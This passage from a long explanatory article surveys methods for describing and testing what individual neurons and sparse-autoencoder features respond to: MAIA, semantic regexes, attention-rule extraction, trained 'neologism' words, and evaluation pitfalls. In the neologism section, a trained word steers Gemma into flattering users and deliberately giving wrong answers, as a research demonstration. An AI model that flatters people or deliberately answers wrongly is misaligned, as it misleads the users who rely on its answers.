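On the ResNet-50, the weighted sums lead second place by only slightly more than the margin of error. Oikarinen and colleagues also report a larger lead when they combine the workers' marks with SigLIP's estimates. But the concepts in the weighted sums were chosen using SigLIP, so the scores in the table, which rely on the workers' marks alone, are fairer.

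The test also barely measures location, because workers judged only whether a description applied to an image, so "cylinders" and "sides of cylinders" would get almost the same score. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge, and that language-model methods might do better on the cleaner units of a sparse autoencoder.

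MAIA ran on GPT-4o in this comparison, and stronger models are now available. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes in its experiments, but its descriptions would still be too narrow if it studied only the strongest activations. An agent could also look at moderate activations.

Newer agents mostly address other weaknesses. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to explain polysemantic units in language models. It criticises methods that write one description in a single pass for assuming that one concept dominates a unit. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses one agent to find features and another to explain them. A user can ask for safety-related features without knowing which units to examine. Separating the agents also keeps evidence from the search out of the explaining agent's context, where it would make the explanations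 worse. These systems explain units in language models, so their results can't be ranked against those for image units.

Cost also affects the choice of method. Oikarinen and colleagues paid about $65 to describe 100 units of the ResNet-50 with MAIA and $116 for 100 units of the vision transformer. These totals include second attempts for about 10 and 20 units, respectively, that got no description the first time. Even the lower price, 65 cents a unit, is more than the 24 cents that Hernandez and colleagues paid three people to describe one. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder but affordable once a selection step has reduced them to a handful. The price hardly matters to someone with a single puzzling unit, such as the one for the sides of cylinders.

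## Using a structured language or coining new words

An English phrase can describe almost any unit, but people may disagree about what the phrase covers, such as whether "cylinders" includes tapered glasses. One response is to use ordinary words but restrict how they can be combined. Another is to coin a word for a concept that has no name.

### A grammar with ordinary words inside it

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a structured language for describing features of language models, mostly those found by sparse autoencoders. English labels for these features are often loose. For example, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature that seems to fire on verbs whose subject or object is a body part, and describes its automatic label as partly inaccurate.

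The new language is named after regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. It has three primitives (the first three rows below) and four ways to modify or combine them.

| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Anything in a category | "red" and "blue", for the field "color" |
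| Context | A pattern, but only in text on a given subject | "blue" in "a blue state", not in "blue skies" |
| Sequence | One pattern directly after another | A time followed by "p.m." |
| Alternation | Either of two patterns | "and" or "or" |
| Question mark | A pattern that may be missing | A colour before the name of a flower |

One of the paper's examples is

`[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]`

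This pattern requires the exact word "a", then optionally a colour, then a flower. It matches "a red rose" and "a daisy". It doesn't match "the red rose", which lacks "a", or "a very red rose", because the pattern doesn't allow for "very".

Boggust and colleagues surveyed thousands of features and added a component to their grammar whenever they found a recurring pattern that needed one. The grammar has no NOT, so "water that isn't blue" would have to go inside a field as an ordinary phrase. A field can hold any phrase, and a person or a model still has to decide what fits the phrase. The grammar therefore limits the imprecision of English to the fields but doesn't remove it.

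*NILE* (2026), which isn't about neural networks, describes sets of strings in a fully formal language whose expressions are close to English. "Three a's" becomes HAS(=3,a), and "three consecutive a's" becomes HAS(REP(=3,a)). By comparing the two expressions, a program can work out that the first lacks the requirement that the letters be consecutive. A program could compare the structure of two semantic regexes in the same way, but not the phrases in their fields.

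### How structured descriptions compare with English

For each feature, GPT-4o-mini read ten passages that activate it strongly and wrote a semantic regex. It also wrote English descriptions using two existing methods, then tested all the descriptions. The table compares the regexes with the better English method on five of the six tests, using features from GPT-2, a small early language model.

| Test | What it measures | English | Semantic regex |
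|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether text written from the description activates the feature | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | Whether the description separates activating passages from random ones | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | The same, for the exact words that activate the feature | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Purity | Roughly, how many of the passages that fit the description activate the feature | 0.78 | 0.66 |
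| Faithfulness | Whether the description fits what the model writes when the feature is turned up | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Across six tests and three sets of features, English has a higher average than the regexes in 17 of 18 comparisons. Boggust and colleagues still conclude that the regexes are as accurate as English, relying partly on a statistical test that counts a loss of less than 5% as a tie. The regexes passed this statistical test in five of the 18 comparisons. Some of the gap may come from the model that did the testing, which had learned the new language from a short prompt and sometimes misread it. The regexes did beat the other English method on several measures.

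The regexes are also shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 for the better English method. When GPT-4o-mini described the same feature several times from different passages, it produced identical regexes 33.6% of the time, while the better English method never produced identical descriptions. This comparison exaggerates the difference in consistency, because two English sentences can differ in wording and mean the same thing. The regexes' length probably doesn't fully explain their consistency, since the other English method, with a median of 55 characters, gave identical descriptions only 12.2% of the time.

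In a user study, 24 AI experts from the researchers' own institution read descriptions of 12 features. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss. The regex descriptions scored at least as high as the English ones on nine of the 12 features.

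One of these features responds to forms of "expected to". Its English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation, so one participant offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but the sentence activated the feature strongly. The regex contained only the lexeme "expect" and the symbol "to". A short description was a disadvantage for another feature, which responds to days of the week in full sentences. Many participants who saw only the field "days of the week" wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature weakly.

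Only about six people saw each description. The researchers also chose features whose descriptions were accurate in both forms, so the study shows how well people understand a correct description but not how often the method finds one.

English labels can be precise too. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates them from a feature's direction in the network instead of from example passages. It labelled one feature "forever", where the existing label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states". In the passages, the feature was consistently most active on the word "forever", which supports the narrower label. In a semantic regex, the writer must choose between a symbol and a field, so it is always clear whether the description refers to the word or the idea.

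### Rules from the network's weights

Semantic regexes start from examples of what activates a feature. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) instead derives rules from the network's weights. The paper studies *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. At each word, a head gives every word so far a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. It then adds up the words' contributions in proportion to their shares.

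For any feature of the head's output, the weights give two kinds of score. An *attention score* for a pair of words measures how strongly the current word attends to the earlier one. A *value score* measures how much the earlier word raises or lowers the feature. Together they produce three kinds of rule:

- A *skip-gram rule* activates the feature when one word follows another at any distance. One feature fires on "then" after an earlier "If".
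- An *absence rule* suppresses it when a certain word is present. One feature fires on "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears.
- A *counting rule* depends on how often a word appears. One feature tends to fire more strongly when "games" appears several times.

Absence rules arise because a fixed total of attention is divided among the words. Suppose "://" has a weight of 3 and the other words have a combined weight of 1, so "://" gets 3/4 of the attention. Adding "twitter" with a weight of 4 reduces that share to 3/8, and a second "twitter" reduces it to 3/12. These numbers are invented, but when Friedman and colleagues inserted distracting words into real passages, the activation likewise fell as they added more copies.

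A person who reads only the passages that activate a feature most strongly will probably miss the absence rule, because those passages are unlikely to contain the word that suppresses the feature. Such rules seem to be common, but the paper is inconsistent about what share of features in the first layer of GPT-2 have one, reporting over a fourth in one place and over a third in another.

To test skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues predicted that a feature would be active whenever any of its rules applied. They report that about 100 rules describe most features well, but that features in later layers need more rules and are described less well. They compared the passages that activated a feature most strongly with passages that did not activate it at all. They point out that this comparison favours rules that are too broad, because few of the inactive passages resemble the active ones.

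The reader has to work out the general idea from a list of 100 rules joined by OR, as with the long formula for sports fields. For example, one feature related to cars has rules such as "vehicle ... sober" and "truck ... seat".

### What carries over to images

Several components have close counterparts among the image operators described earlier.

| In text | Closest counterpart in images |
|---|---|
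| Field | A general concept, with a mask from WordNet or a segmentation model |
| Alternation | OR |
| Context | A scene label, or WITH |
| Skip-gram rule | WITH |
| Absence rule | WITHOUT |
| Counting rule | A minimum number of objects in the picture |
| Sequence | Relations such as ABOVE and NEAR |
| Symbol and lexeme | None |

Symbols work for text because a word has the same letters each time it appears. Exact matching is useless for images because two photographs of the same object almost never have identical pixels. The sequence relation would also need several replacements, since text runs in one direction and images extend in two. The method for extracting rules from weights would be harder to transfer. It depends on attention, which ordinary convolutional networks lack, and it requires each input to the first layer to be a known word, while image patches have no such names.

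*SeFaR* (2026), which tests the robustness of image networks, has a small grammar for the contents of a scene. In one rule, "VehicleInFront" breaks down into a type, a colour and an underscore, which stands for further, unlisted properties. Descriptions of units could also use an underscore to mark a known gap. But this grammar puts position inside the name, so a program can't determine from the name alone that "VehicleInFront" and "VehicleToLeft" differ only in position, as it could if position were a separate component.

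The two invented units and the real one for grass around animals could have the following descriptions. The notation is illustrative and doesn't come from any of the papers.

- `shape(cylinder) AND surface(curved)`
- `colour(brown) AND (kind(animal) OR kind(food))`
- `kind(grass) NEAR kind(animal)`

The word before each bracket gives the type of property, so `colour(orange)` can't be confused with `kind(orange)`. The words inside the brackets are ordinary English.

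The first description also covers candles and chimneys, so it avoids the need for a separate label for every cylindrical object. In the invented dataset, the column, the can and the bottle cover 300 pixels, and the unit fires on the 90 that show their sides. If "curved" covers those 90 pixels, 10 more on the neck of the bottle and 200 on some footballs, then "cylinder" and "curved" each score 90 / 300 = 0.30 alone and 90 / 100 = 0.90 together. This works only if a segmentation model can recognise cylinders and curved surfaces, which nobody has shown.

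People could still disagree about tapered glasses, but now they would know that they disagree about "cylinder" and not about "curved".

### The argument for new words

A grammar doesn't help when no suitable phrase exists to fill its slots. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this will happen often because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They cite earlier work that extracted unfamiliar, unnamed chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program stronger than any human player, and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters.

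They think a good new word, or *neologism*, can be specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. It can also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat", and it guards against wishful thinking. For example, researchers named a unit the "sentiment neuron" because its activation followed the tone of a text fairly well. A new name, such as "sentiment_M", would have reminded everyone that the machine's concept may differ from the human one.

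The paper also considers the objection that existing words are enough because a longer description can always replace a new word. It replies that such a description may be possible for any concept but could be too cumbersome to use. This claim is weaker than the title suggests, and it resembles the earlier case for defining "animal" from a list of species.

### Training a word

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary, with its own embedding. The embedding starts as a copy of an unrelated word's, and it is the only part of the model that training changes. To teach a word for short answers, the researchers added "Give me a ~short answer" to ordinary questions and adjusted the embedding until the model preferred short answers to its usual long ones.

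They measured success as the share of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples that was closed. For a word used to request one-sentence answers, the model's answers usually averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2, so an average of 22 sentences would close half the gap.

They then asked the model what each new word meant. They checked each answer by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and measuring the effect, a test they call *plug-in evaluation*. The table gives the share of the gap closed for five of the seven words they trained for Gemma, a small open model from Google. A larger model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word.

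| Trained behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The words clearly work, and most of the long descriptions do too. In an informal experiment, the model also listed "lack" as a synonym for its word for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to one sentence. The same request also shortened the answers of Gemini, a larger model from the same company. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because people see no connection between "lack" and brevity.

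A description can pass plug-in evaluation by having the right effect even if its meaning is wrong. When Gemma produced "lack", it also described the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". The description for wrong answers specifies random words and incomplete sentences, while the training examples were meant to be factually wrong. It still scored 127%, probably because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer.

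Some of the synonyms may also come from the embedding's starting point. The new word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The new word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Repeating the training from other starting words would show which synonyms come from the training.

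### When a new word is worth having

If ordinary words already express a concept, a trained word adds little. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words for Mistral 7B, another small model. The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and a plain English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. Using both words at once lowered the result for answers suited to children to 23.4%, a poor result for a method whose words are supposed to combine.

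Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success combining words when they trained three together. One word stood for short answers, another for answers with more numbers, and the third for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. The third concept is hard to convey in English, and its word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing five examples. For short answers, the examples did better than the word (92% against 74%).

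Later work uses trained words for other purposes. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a word for an unwanted trait by having the model answer questions about the trait as well as follow requests that contain the word. The researchers then use the word as the entire system prompt during further training and remove it before anyone uses the model. The method is meant to control the model's behaviour and doesn't require a person to know what the word means.

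### Does a word that nobody can paraphrase explain anything?

If people can't use the word "zib", coining it for a mysterious concept only gives the mystery a name. But people often learn to use a word before they can define it. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people learned an invented verb, "blork", from examples. One participant worked out that white things blork red things but couldn't think of a word with a similar meaning. Because the participant had found a rule, the case doesn't show that people can understand a word they can't describe at all.

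A stronger reply is that people can learn from examples what a description can't convey. If people who have seen examples of "zib" can pick out new ones, as in the learnability test described earlier, the word gives them information about pictures they haven't seen. Otherwise, "zib" is no more informative than "unit 102".

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim give a small example of learning from a word's effects. They trained a new word for "good" on the answers that Gemma itself rated highest and lowest. Asking for an "extremely" good answer in this sense produced an effusive tiramisu recipe, and asking for an "extremely not" good one produced a refusal. Gemma's average ratings for the two kinds of answer were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. A reader can begin to see from the answers what Gemma rates as good. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim count a new word as a success if it lets people communicate something useful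 to the machine, such as a request that it follows, so a word can succeed even if the person using it doesn't understand it.

### Naming a concept or naming a unit

The new words in these experiments name behaviours of the whole model. The trained embedding affects every later layer, and the method does not connect it to a particular unit. The concept may be spread over many units that also do other things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) examined 50 units and 50 sparse autoencoder features in a language model, and found that the units typically fired in several unrelated contexts. A word for one concept would describe such a unit badly. One could instead coin a word for everything that activates the unit, which would fit by definition but might cover things as unrelated as dog faces and cupcakes.

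Researchers could train a word on a unit's images with a model that accepts both pictures and text. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) trained the invented words "wug" and "wugs" in such a model, using images in one condition, and then used them in sentences. In most of the paper's printed examples, the model wrote "wug" after "one" and "wugs" after larger numbers. These examples come from the best of several training runs, but they suggest that a word learned from pictures can work in text.

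For the cylinder unit, the training pictures would again need lids and boxes as counterexamples, or the new word might just mean "can". The cylinder and brown units also already have good English descriptions, so a new word for either would only be an abbreviation. A better candidate would be a unit that does well on the learnability test but badly on the describability test.

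## Testing whether a description is right

A description, whether it is a formula, a sentence or a coined word, is right if the unit fires on the inputs that fit it and on no others. People often use the weakest test, which is to look only at the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and ask what they have in common.

### Patterns in the strongest examples

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how this test can mislead. They gave BERT, a language model from Google, sentences from four collections. From each collection, they read the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given unit in the model's last layer. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of various songs. Those from a Wikipedia collection began with dates and reported events. Those from novels described people taking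 things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each of these sets suggests a clear description of the unit, but the three descriptions are unrelated.

Each unit showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues also examined random directions, arbitrary mixtures of all the units in the layer. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences, and both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from single units, 27 of 33 sets from random directions, and only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. A pattern in the top examples is therefore no evidence that a unit is more meaningful than a random mixture of units.

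If each sentence is a point on a map, with similar sentences close together, the points furthest to the north-east are likely to be neighbours, so they will share a topic even if "north-east" has no meaning. Another collection of sentences occupies a different part of the map, so its furthest points share a different topic. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

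The problem may be milder in image networks. Bau and colleagues found that random mixtures of an AlexNet's units matched far fewer concepts than the original units did. But they matched units against a fixed list of concepts, and people who can name any pattern will find more patterns.

Some patterns hold across collections, but most of those found in one collection don't carry over to the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily as a unit's activation increased. It did for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance alone would produce 1.7% in one collection and almost none in all four.

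They recommend testing on several datasets. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers a check that needs only one. It draws many random samples from the dataset, labels the unit afresh on each, and reports how often each label is chosen. This catches labels that depend on a few odd images. It wouldn't have caught the problem with unit 221, because every sample of Quora questions would contain questions about songs.

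### Overlap

Overlap scores also use inputs that don't activate the unit. Statisticians call activation coverage *recall* and detection accuracy *precision*. IoU combines the two, but it can give the same score to a description that is too broad and one that is too narrow. Here are three descriptions of the brown unit, scored on the invented dataset with five kinds of animal and five kinds of food.

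| Description | Coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| brown AND animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| animal OR food | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| brown AND (animal OR food) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"Brown AND animal" is too specific and misses all the food. "Animal OR food" is too general and includes white horses. Their IoU of 0.50 shows that both are flawed, but only the other two columns show what to fix.

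Many other scores can't tell the right description from one of these wrong ones. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) put 18 scores through two checks, both of which start from a unit's correct or best-matching concept.

- The *missing labels test* removes a random half of the concept's labels, which makes the concept too specific.
- The *extra labels test* adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which makes the concept too general.

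A sound score should fall in both cases. The table shows the share of real units in image and language networks whose score fell noticeably.

| Score | Labels halved | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage (recall) | 98.7% | 0% |
| Detection accuracy (precision) | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Share of inputs classified correctly | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Difference in mean activation with and without the concept | 59.8% | 99.3% |
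| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, on top and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% |

To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in both tests, and also on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. Only IoU, correlation, F1, cosine similarity and AUPRC passed. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds.

Most of the failures occur because units fire rarely. If a unit fires on one input in 10,000, a description that never applies still classifies 99.99% of inputs correctly, so accuracy is nearly useless for testing descriptions.

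Several popular tests use scores that failed. When crowd workers judge only the images that activate a unit most strongly, as they did for Bau and colleagues, their judgements measure something close to coverage, so the broader description "animals" would score as well as "brown animals". Tests that generate new pictures from a description have the opposite bias. They favour descriptions that are too narrow, because they show whether the unit responds to what the description names but not what else it responds to.

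Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units with a known correct description, such as the final units of a classifier, which each stand for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and coverage 0.67. They think IoU does worse than correlation because it reduces each activation to a yes or no.

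Measuring correlation is expensive if people have to judge every input. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduced the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720. Much of the saving came from importance sampling, which shows people the most informative inputs more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling. The last row of the table shows what happens without such a correction.

### Prediction

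In a prediction test, a person or a model uses the description to predict which new inputs will activate the unit. Unlike an overlap score, this test doesn't depend on existing labels.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) reported an early and discouraging result in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. From the descriptions that GPT-4 had written for units of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, using the method of Bills and colleagues, they sampled 300 whose simulated activations had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the real ones. Only about 0.6% of the units met that standard.

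Each unit's description was tested on two sets of sentences. The first set contained words that fit the description, and the share on which the unit fired gave the precision, which averaged 0.64. The second contained words on which the unit fired, and the share that fit the description gave the recall, which averaged 0.50. A unit labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a class on Wednesday, but not in one about shopping on Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Descriptions paired with random units scored zero, so the original descriptions captured something, but half of what activated the units didn't fit them.

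The original scores were misleading because each came from only ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires only on "2000" but is described as "2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%, so the description will nearly always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

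Prediction also exposes vague wording. One description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the unit should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions in the full collection contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

Recent results are better, though they concern sparse autoencoder features and use different scores. One such score is *generative accuracy*. In *SAGE* (2025), a language model writes sentences from the description alone, and a sentence succeeds if it activates the feature to at least about half the level of its strongest known examples. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of the same name for three language models. Each cell in the table gives the percentages for two layers.

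| Writer of the description | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0, 27.8 | 33.9, 27.9 | 37.6, 16.2 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9, 49.3 | 54.5, 46.7 | 35.3, 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0, 49.4 | 55.7, 49.7 | 44.4, 18.8 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1, 54.5 | 58.4, 52.3 | 53.6, 26.6 |

Stronger models generally write better descriptions, and current models may do better than these two from 2025. SAEExplainer, a model trained for the task, does best throughout. But its training rewarded descriptions when text generated from them activated the feature, which is nearly what the test measures. Tests on generated text also favour narrow descriptions. For one feature, SAEExplainer wrote a long description that named the Dart programming language and several Dart files and terms. A sentence built from those terms activated the feature more strongly than any recorded example.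 This shows that the terms activate the feature, but not whether other code does too.

The opposite error, a description that is too broad, also seems common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models turned descriptions into search patterns. About half of the features matched their patterns almost perfectly, while the descriptions of the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The paper gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". A description that mentioned only "Tom" would fit every activation but would also predict many that don't occur.

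The choice of inactive examples affects whether a test catches such an error. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a model was given a feature's description and tried to pick, from ten passages, the five that had activated the feature. It was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the other five passages came from the top activations of other features, and most were probably about something quite different. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder examples, in which a similar feature fires but the one under test doesn't. It also tests on different articles from those used to write the description, includes both weak and strong activations, and uses one language model to test another's descriptions.

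### Contrast sets

A *contrast set* extends the search for hard examples. One lists the rival descriptions, then builds inputs for which they give different predictions. For the cylinder unit, plausible rivals are "cylindrical objects", "pairs of upright edges" and "shading that changes from left to right".

| Picture | Sides of cylinders | Cylindrical objects | Upright edges | Left-to-right shading |
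|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright can | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Flat-fronted box with the same outline, evenly lit | no | no | yes | no |
| Can seen from directly above | no | yes | no | no |
| Wall painted with soft-edged stripes | no | no | no | yes |
| Can lying on its side | yes | yes | no | no |

No two columns are the same, so a clear response to each picture would rule out at least three of the four descriptions. The upright can is also useful, because "cylindrical objects" predicts activity on both the lid and the side.

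The picture of the painted wall should include something that reveals the flat surface, such as a straight top edge. Otherwise, if the paint imitated a row of columns perfectly, the picture would be identical to a photograph of columns, and no network could tell them apart. If the unit still fires when the picture includes such a cue, "surfaces that look like the sides of cylinders" may be a fairer description than "shading".

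For the brown unit, the set pairs each colour with each category. The last column gives the other reading of the English phrase, in which the food can be any colour.

| Picture | Brown animals and brown foods | Brown things | Animals and foods | Brown animals and any food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown horse | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| White horse | no | no | yes | no |
| Brown bread | yes | yes | yes | yes |
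| Lettuce | no | no | yes | yes |
| Brown leather shoe | no | yes | no | no |
| White leather shoe | no | no | no | no |

Real responses vary in strength, so it helps to compare differences. Suppose the activation is 10 for the brown horse, 1 for the white horse, 2 for the brown shoe and 1 for the white shoe. Brown adds 9 for a horse but only 1 for a shoe. A weighted sum of "brown" and "animal" predicts equal differences, so this result would count against it.

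A contrast set can rule out only the rival descriptions that somebody thought of. "Brown things with a soft texture" makes the same predictions as "brown animals and brown foods" for all six pictures, so separating them would require another picture, such as one of a brown woollen blanket. Each picture also needs several versions, because two photographs of horses differ in much more than colour.

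Editing a single photograph reduces such accidental differences. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) does this for a driving network. One model detects the objects in a camera image, a second proposes one change from a permitted list, and an image editor makes the change. The researchers then record how much each feature's activation rises or falls. The same procedure could turn a brown horse white, though someone should check that the editor hasn't also changed the background or the horse's texture.

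### Does the network use what the unit detects?

All these tests measure what activates a unit. A unit's activation can follow a concept closely even if the rest of the network doesn't use the unit's output, so testing a claim about what the unit does for the network requires an intervention.

Huang and colleagues tested descriptions by replacing a unit's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, a model given "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2024. To test a unit thought to represent years, they would replace its activation on this sentence with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the unit carries the year and the model relies on it, the answer should change to 2001. They tested both single units and groups of units, on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places.

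On most tasks, with numbers the exception, units chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as units chosen at random. Units chosen because their activations followed the relevant words had much more effect, so the descriptions were poor guides to which units mattered. Even so, Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single unit was enough. This doesn't prove that a description of what activates a unit is wrong, because the model may spread the same information over hundreds of units.

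*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a successful intervention supports a claim about the change the researchers made, and that explaining how the unmodified network works requires further evidence. An edited activation may be one that the network never produces by itself.

### Checking against a known answer

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark of synthetic units mentioned earlier, contains over 2,000 functions: 1,000 on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters, and a smaller group that imitate units or larger parts of a language model. Some functions in this last group return a high value for words associated with one concept, or with either of two concepts. Others map each country to its capital but return "undefined" for countries on one continent, to test whether a method detects the exception.

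To score a description in words, another language model reads it and picks which of three examples belongs to the function, so random guessing is right a third of the time. The table gives the results for GPT-4 on concepts and on relations such as the one between a country and its capital.

| What GPT-4 could use | Concepts | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Only experiments of its own | 0.56 | 0.78 |
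| Only a fixed set of examples | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Without examples to start from, the agent tended to try simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function for *The New York Times* or for spiders. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

The agent also overgeneralized. For a function whose true concept was road transport, it saw values of 0.98 for "car" and "bus" but 0.13 for "train", and still answered "ground transportation vehicles". This error would probably not lower its score, because the wrong examples used in scoring come from unrelated functions. For string functions, GPT-4 scored 0.82 on descriptions in words but only 0.23 when its code had to reproduce the function's outputs exactly.

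MAIA's synthetic image units extend the idea to pictures, but only to concepts that a segmentation model can find. Computer graphics could remove this limit for the cylinder unit, because a program that draws a three-dimensional scene can record which surface each pixel shows. Researchers could then build a unit that fires exactly on the sides of cylinders and test which methods describe it correctly. Success would show that a method can find such descriptions, but not that its description of a particular real unit is right.

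Published findings about real networks are a less reliable standard for checking descriptions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's explanations with those of human experts for six groups of language-model components. One component had been published as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before the current one. But in a test on 150 passages, the preceding word got the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that disagreed with the published description might have been right. An agent might also have matched the description by remembering it, and Haklay and colleagues found signs of memorisation in at least one of the six tasks.

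### Why a richer language needs new data

The more descriptions a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that fits by luck. Suppose we record whether a unit fires on each of 20 pictures. A description unrelated to the unit, which is right about each picture with probability one half, will match all 20 about once in a million times (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

Mu and Andreas's language has about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts. If each formula's answers were independent coin tosses, about 11,000 formulas would match every picture. Adding Harth's relational operators gives about 390 billion formulas, of which 370,000 would match. Real formulas don't behave like independent coin tosses, so the exact numbers mean little, but a perfect score is still weaker evidence when it comes from a richer language.

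Testing on new pictures solves most of this problem. If we choose one description and then test it on 20 pictures that played no part in the choice, the chance of a lucky match is again about one in a million, however many descriptions the search considered. If someone revises the description after seeing the result, for example by adding "AND NOT leash", they need another new set of pictures, because the first set has become part of the search.

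The split also has to keep each photograph whole. If half the pixels of a photograph go into the search and half into the test, a formula that only identifies that photograph will do well on both. A random split of one dataset can still hide the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, because new Quora questions would still make it look as if unit 221 responds to songs.

A stricter test for the cylinder unit would use kitchen photographs to search for a description and street photographs to check it. A formula that lists the sides of cans, jars and candles might fit the kitchen photographs perfectly but miss every chimney and lamp post, whereas "sides of cylinders" would predict the unit's response to those too.
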